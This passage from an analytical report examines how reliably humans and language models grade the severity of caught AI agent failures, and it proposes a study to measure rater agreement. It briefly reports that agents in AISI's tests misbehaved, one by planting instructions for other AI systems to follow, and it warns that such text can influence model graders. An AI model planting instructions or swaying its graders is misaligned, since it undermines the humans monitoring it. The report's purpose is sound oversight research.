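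The concern also applies beyond companies. AISI both designed the evaluation in which the agents misbehaved and assessed how much harm they could have done. It plans to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, conduct its own review.

### Language models as graders

People can't review everything agents do. AISI's investigation covered more than 212,000 messages, about 1,700 per run, and staff combined automated scanning with their own analysis. Language models will probably grade many of the caught failures, so it is important to know what their agreement with human raters shows.

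In MIT's pilot, several of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' final severity grades at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Matching the final grades is easier than matching one reviewer's grades, because the two reviewers settled the final grades by discussion, which presumably removed some of their individual errors. If one reviewer's grades have a reliability of 0.31, the average of two reviewers' grades has a reliability of 0.47. A model exactly as reliable as one reviewer would then be expected to reach √(0.31 × 0.47), or 0.38, against that average, and so would appear to beat the human baseline of 0.31.

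*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses a fairer method to compare a model with human graders. Three people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 samples. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the mean of the other two, then compared the model's ratings with that same mean. Because the model and the person are measured against the same ratings, a difference in their results reflects the graders.

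The models in MIT's study did poorly on the AI Act's risk tiers at first, and four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than expected by chance. The team asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every scheme. But the team developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones. MIT describes the study as a pilot and plans a larger one.

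A model can also agree with people better than they agree with each other because its ratings are more consistent. For the academic runs in *PreAct-Bench*, alpha was 0.54 between two people and 0.65 between people and the model GPT-5-mini. If alpha behaves like a correlation, those figures imply a reliability of about 0.78 for the model (0.65² / 0.54), which would mean its ratings had less random error than the people's on these cases. The model could still share a bias with the people, or have one of its own that this comparison doesn't reveal.

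Repeating a grade does not make it more accurate. Running one model three times is more like asking one person three times than asking three people. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 repeated its classifications 94% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time.

Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of serious failures. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same failure less than 1% of the time. If three-quarters of each model's misses are shared by all three, they will all miss about 15%. The models would agree more often in the second case, but the resulting grades would be much worse. Models that learned from similar text could well miss the same failures, especially new kinds that the text doesn't describe.

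The records that model graders read may also influence their ratings. In AISI's tests, an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, and a model grading a record of that behaviour has to read those instructions too. Some caught failures should therefore go to human raters even when every model rates them minor, and these should be chosen at random so that nothing in the record can influence the choice.

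### Sorting a review queue

Someone who runs a safety team might reply that rough grades are good enough, since a poor ranking is better than none. In Wunder and colleagues' study, a large majority of vulnerability scorers said that scores differ between raters, yet most still found the system useful, one of them as "rough guidance". According to TIME, the researchers behind MIT's tracker likewise hope that it can help policymakers sort large numbers of reports, although nobody has fully validated it.

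Reviewing failures in order of a single rater's scores helps staff find the most severe ones sooner, even when the rater's reliability is 0.376. A failure's true severity is defined here as the average grade that a very large panel would give it. If the scores follow a bell curve, staff will find about 61% of the most severe tenth in the first fifth of the queue and about 90% in the first half, compared with 20% and 50% in a random order.

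The same scores work badly as a cut-off. If staff review only the top-scoring tenth of cases, they miss about 60% of the most severe tenth. A low grade should therefore delay a review rather than cancel it. If a team can't read the whole queue, it can review a random sample of the low-graded cases to estimate how many severe ones it is missing.

This defence assumes that the rater's errors are random. If a rater always underrates a certain kind of failure, such as quiet attempts to deceive someone, nearly every example of it will end up at the back of the queue. The defence also doesn't apply to trends, comparisons between companies or legal duties, because those depend on the grades themselves and not just on their order.

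### A study that would measure agreement

A study could measure agreement directly and also test a rule about safeguards, the feature that has the least evidence behind it despite having the strongest argument. It would need about 120 caught failures from several developers and from public sources such as *The Agent Incident Registry*. Most should be sampled at random, including trivial ones, so that the results apply to everyday grading. The rest should be more serious, and the researchers should report the two groups separately because the mix of severities affects kappa.

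A standard form for each failure would list what the agent could access, what it did, who or what stopped it, which safeguards remained and how many people depended on the affected system. It would leave out the names of the developer and the model. Someone not involved in the grading should check the form against the full record, because raters who see only a summary can agree on a misleading account.

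The raters could be 24 people, six each from AI developers, independent testing organisations, software security and accident investigation in other industries. The researchers would randomly assign half of each group to grade potential severity without further guidance. The other half would follow a written rule to assume that the safeguard that stopped the failure did not work, that the others worked as usual, and that the failure happened once, in the setting described. In the maintainer's case, raters following this rule would count AISI's monitoring as a safeguard but not the refusal.

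Working alone, each person would grade 60 of the 120 failures, which gives each failure six grades under each set of instructions. CVSS users take about five minutes per score, and at that speed each person would need five hours. After a month, each person would grade 15 of the same failures again to measure how consistent their own grades are. Staff from developers should receive a mix of their own company's failures and other companies', to test whether they grade their own company's more leniently.

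Raters would choose one of five defined levels and then give the probability of each, as in the Bath test of medication errors. Separate questions would cover how likely the remaining safeguards were to work and whether the agent's behaviour was deceptive. Researchers could then see whether raters who gave different grades disagreed about the harm, the safeguards or the behaviour.

Before collecting grades, the researchers should set a minimum acceptable agreement for each use, higher for legal reporting than for sorting a queue. They should report alpha for an ordered scale, specific agreement on high grades, and the average difference between groups of raters. If two raters grade ten cases and the observed reliability is 0.38, the true value could be from about −0.3 to 0.8. With six grades for each of 120 failures, the range narrows to about 0.29 to 0.46, or slightly wider because the raters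 are also a sample. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 0.38 to 0.55 under the written rule.

Researchers should have several language models from different developers grade the same forms under both sets of instructions. They should compare the models' grades with those of human raters, setting aside one person at a time, and count how often the models make the same mistake. Another 15 cases could be uncaught failures, described only up to the point where someone might have stopped them. The real outcomes of these cases would give a limited check on whether the grades are too high or too low.

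If the written rule raises agreement, developers could adopt it before they compare their grades. If it doesn't, raters probably disagree about facts, such as how long malicious code tends to stay in a project before someone notices it. Researchers could collect those figures from past attacks and print them on the form.
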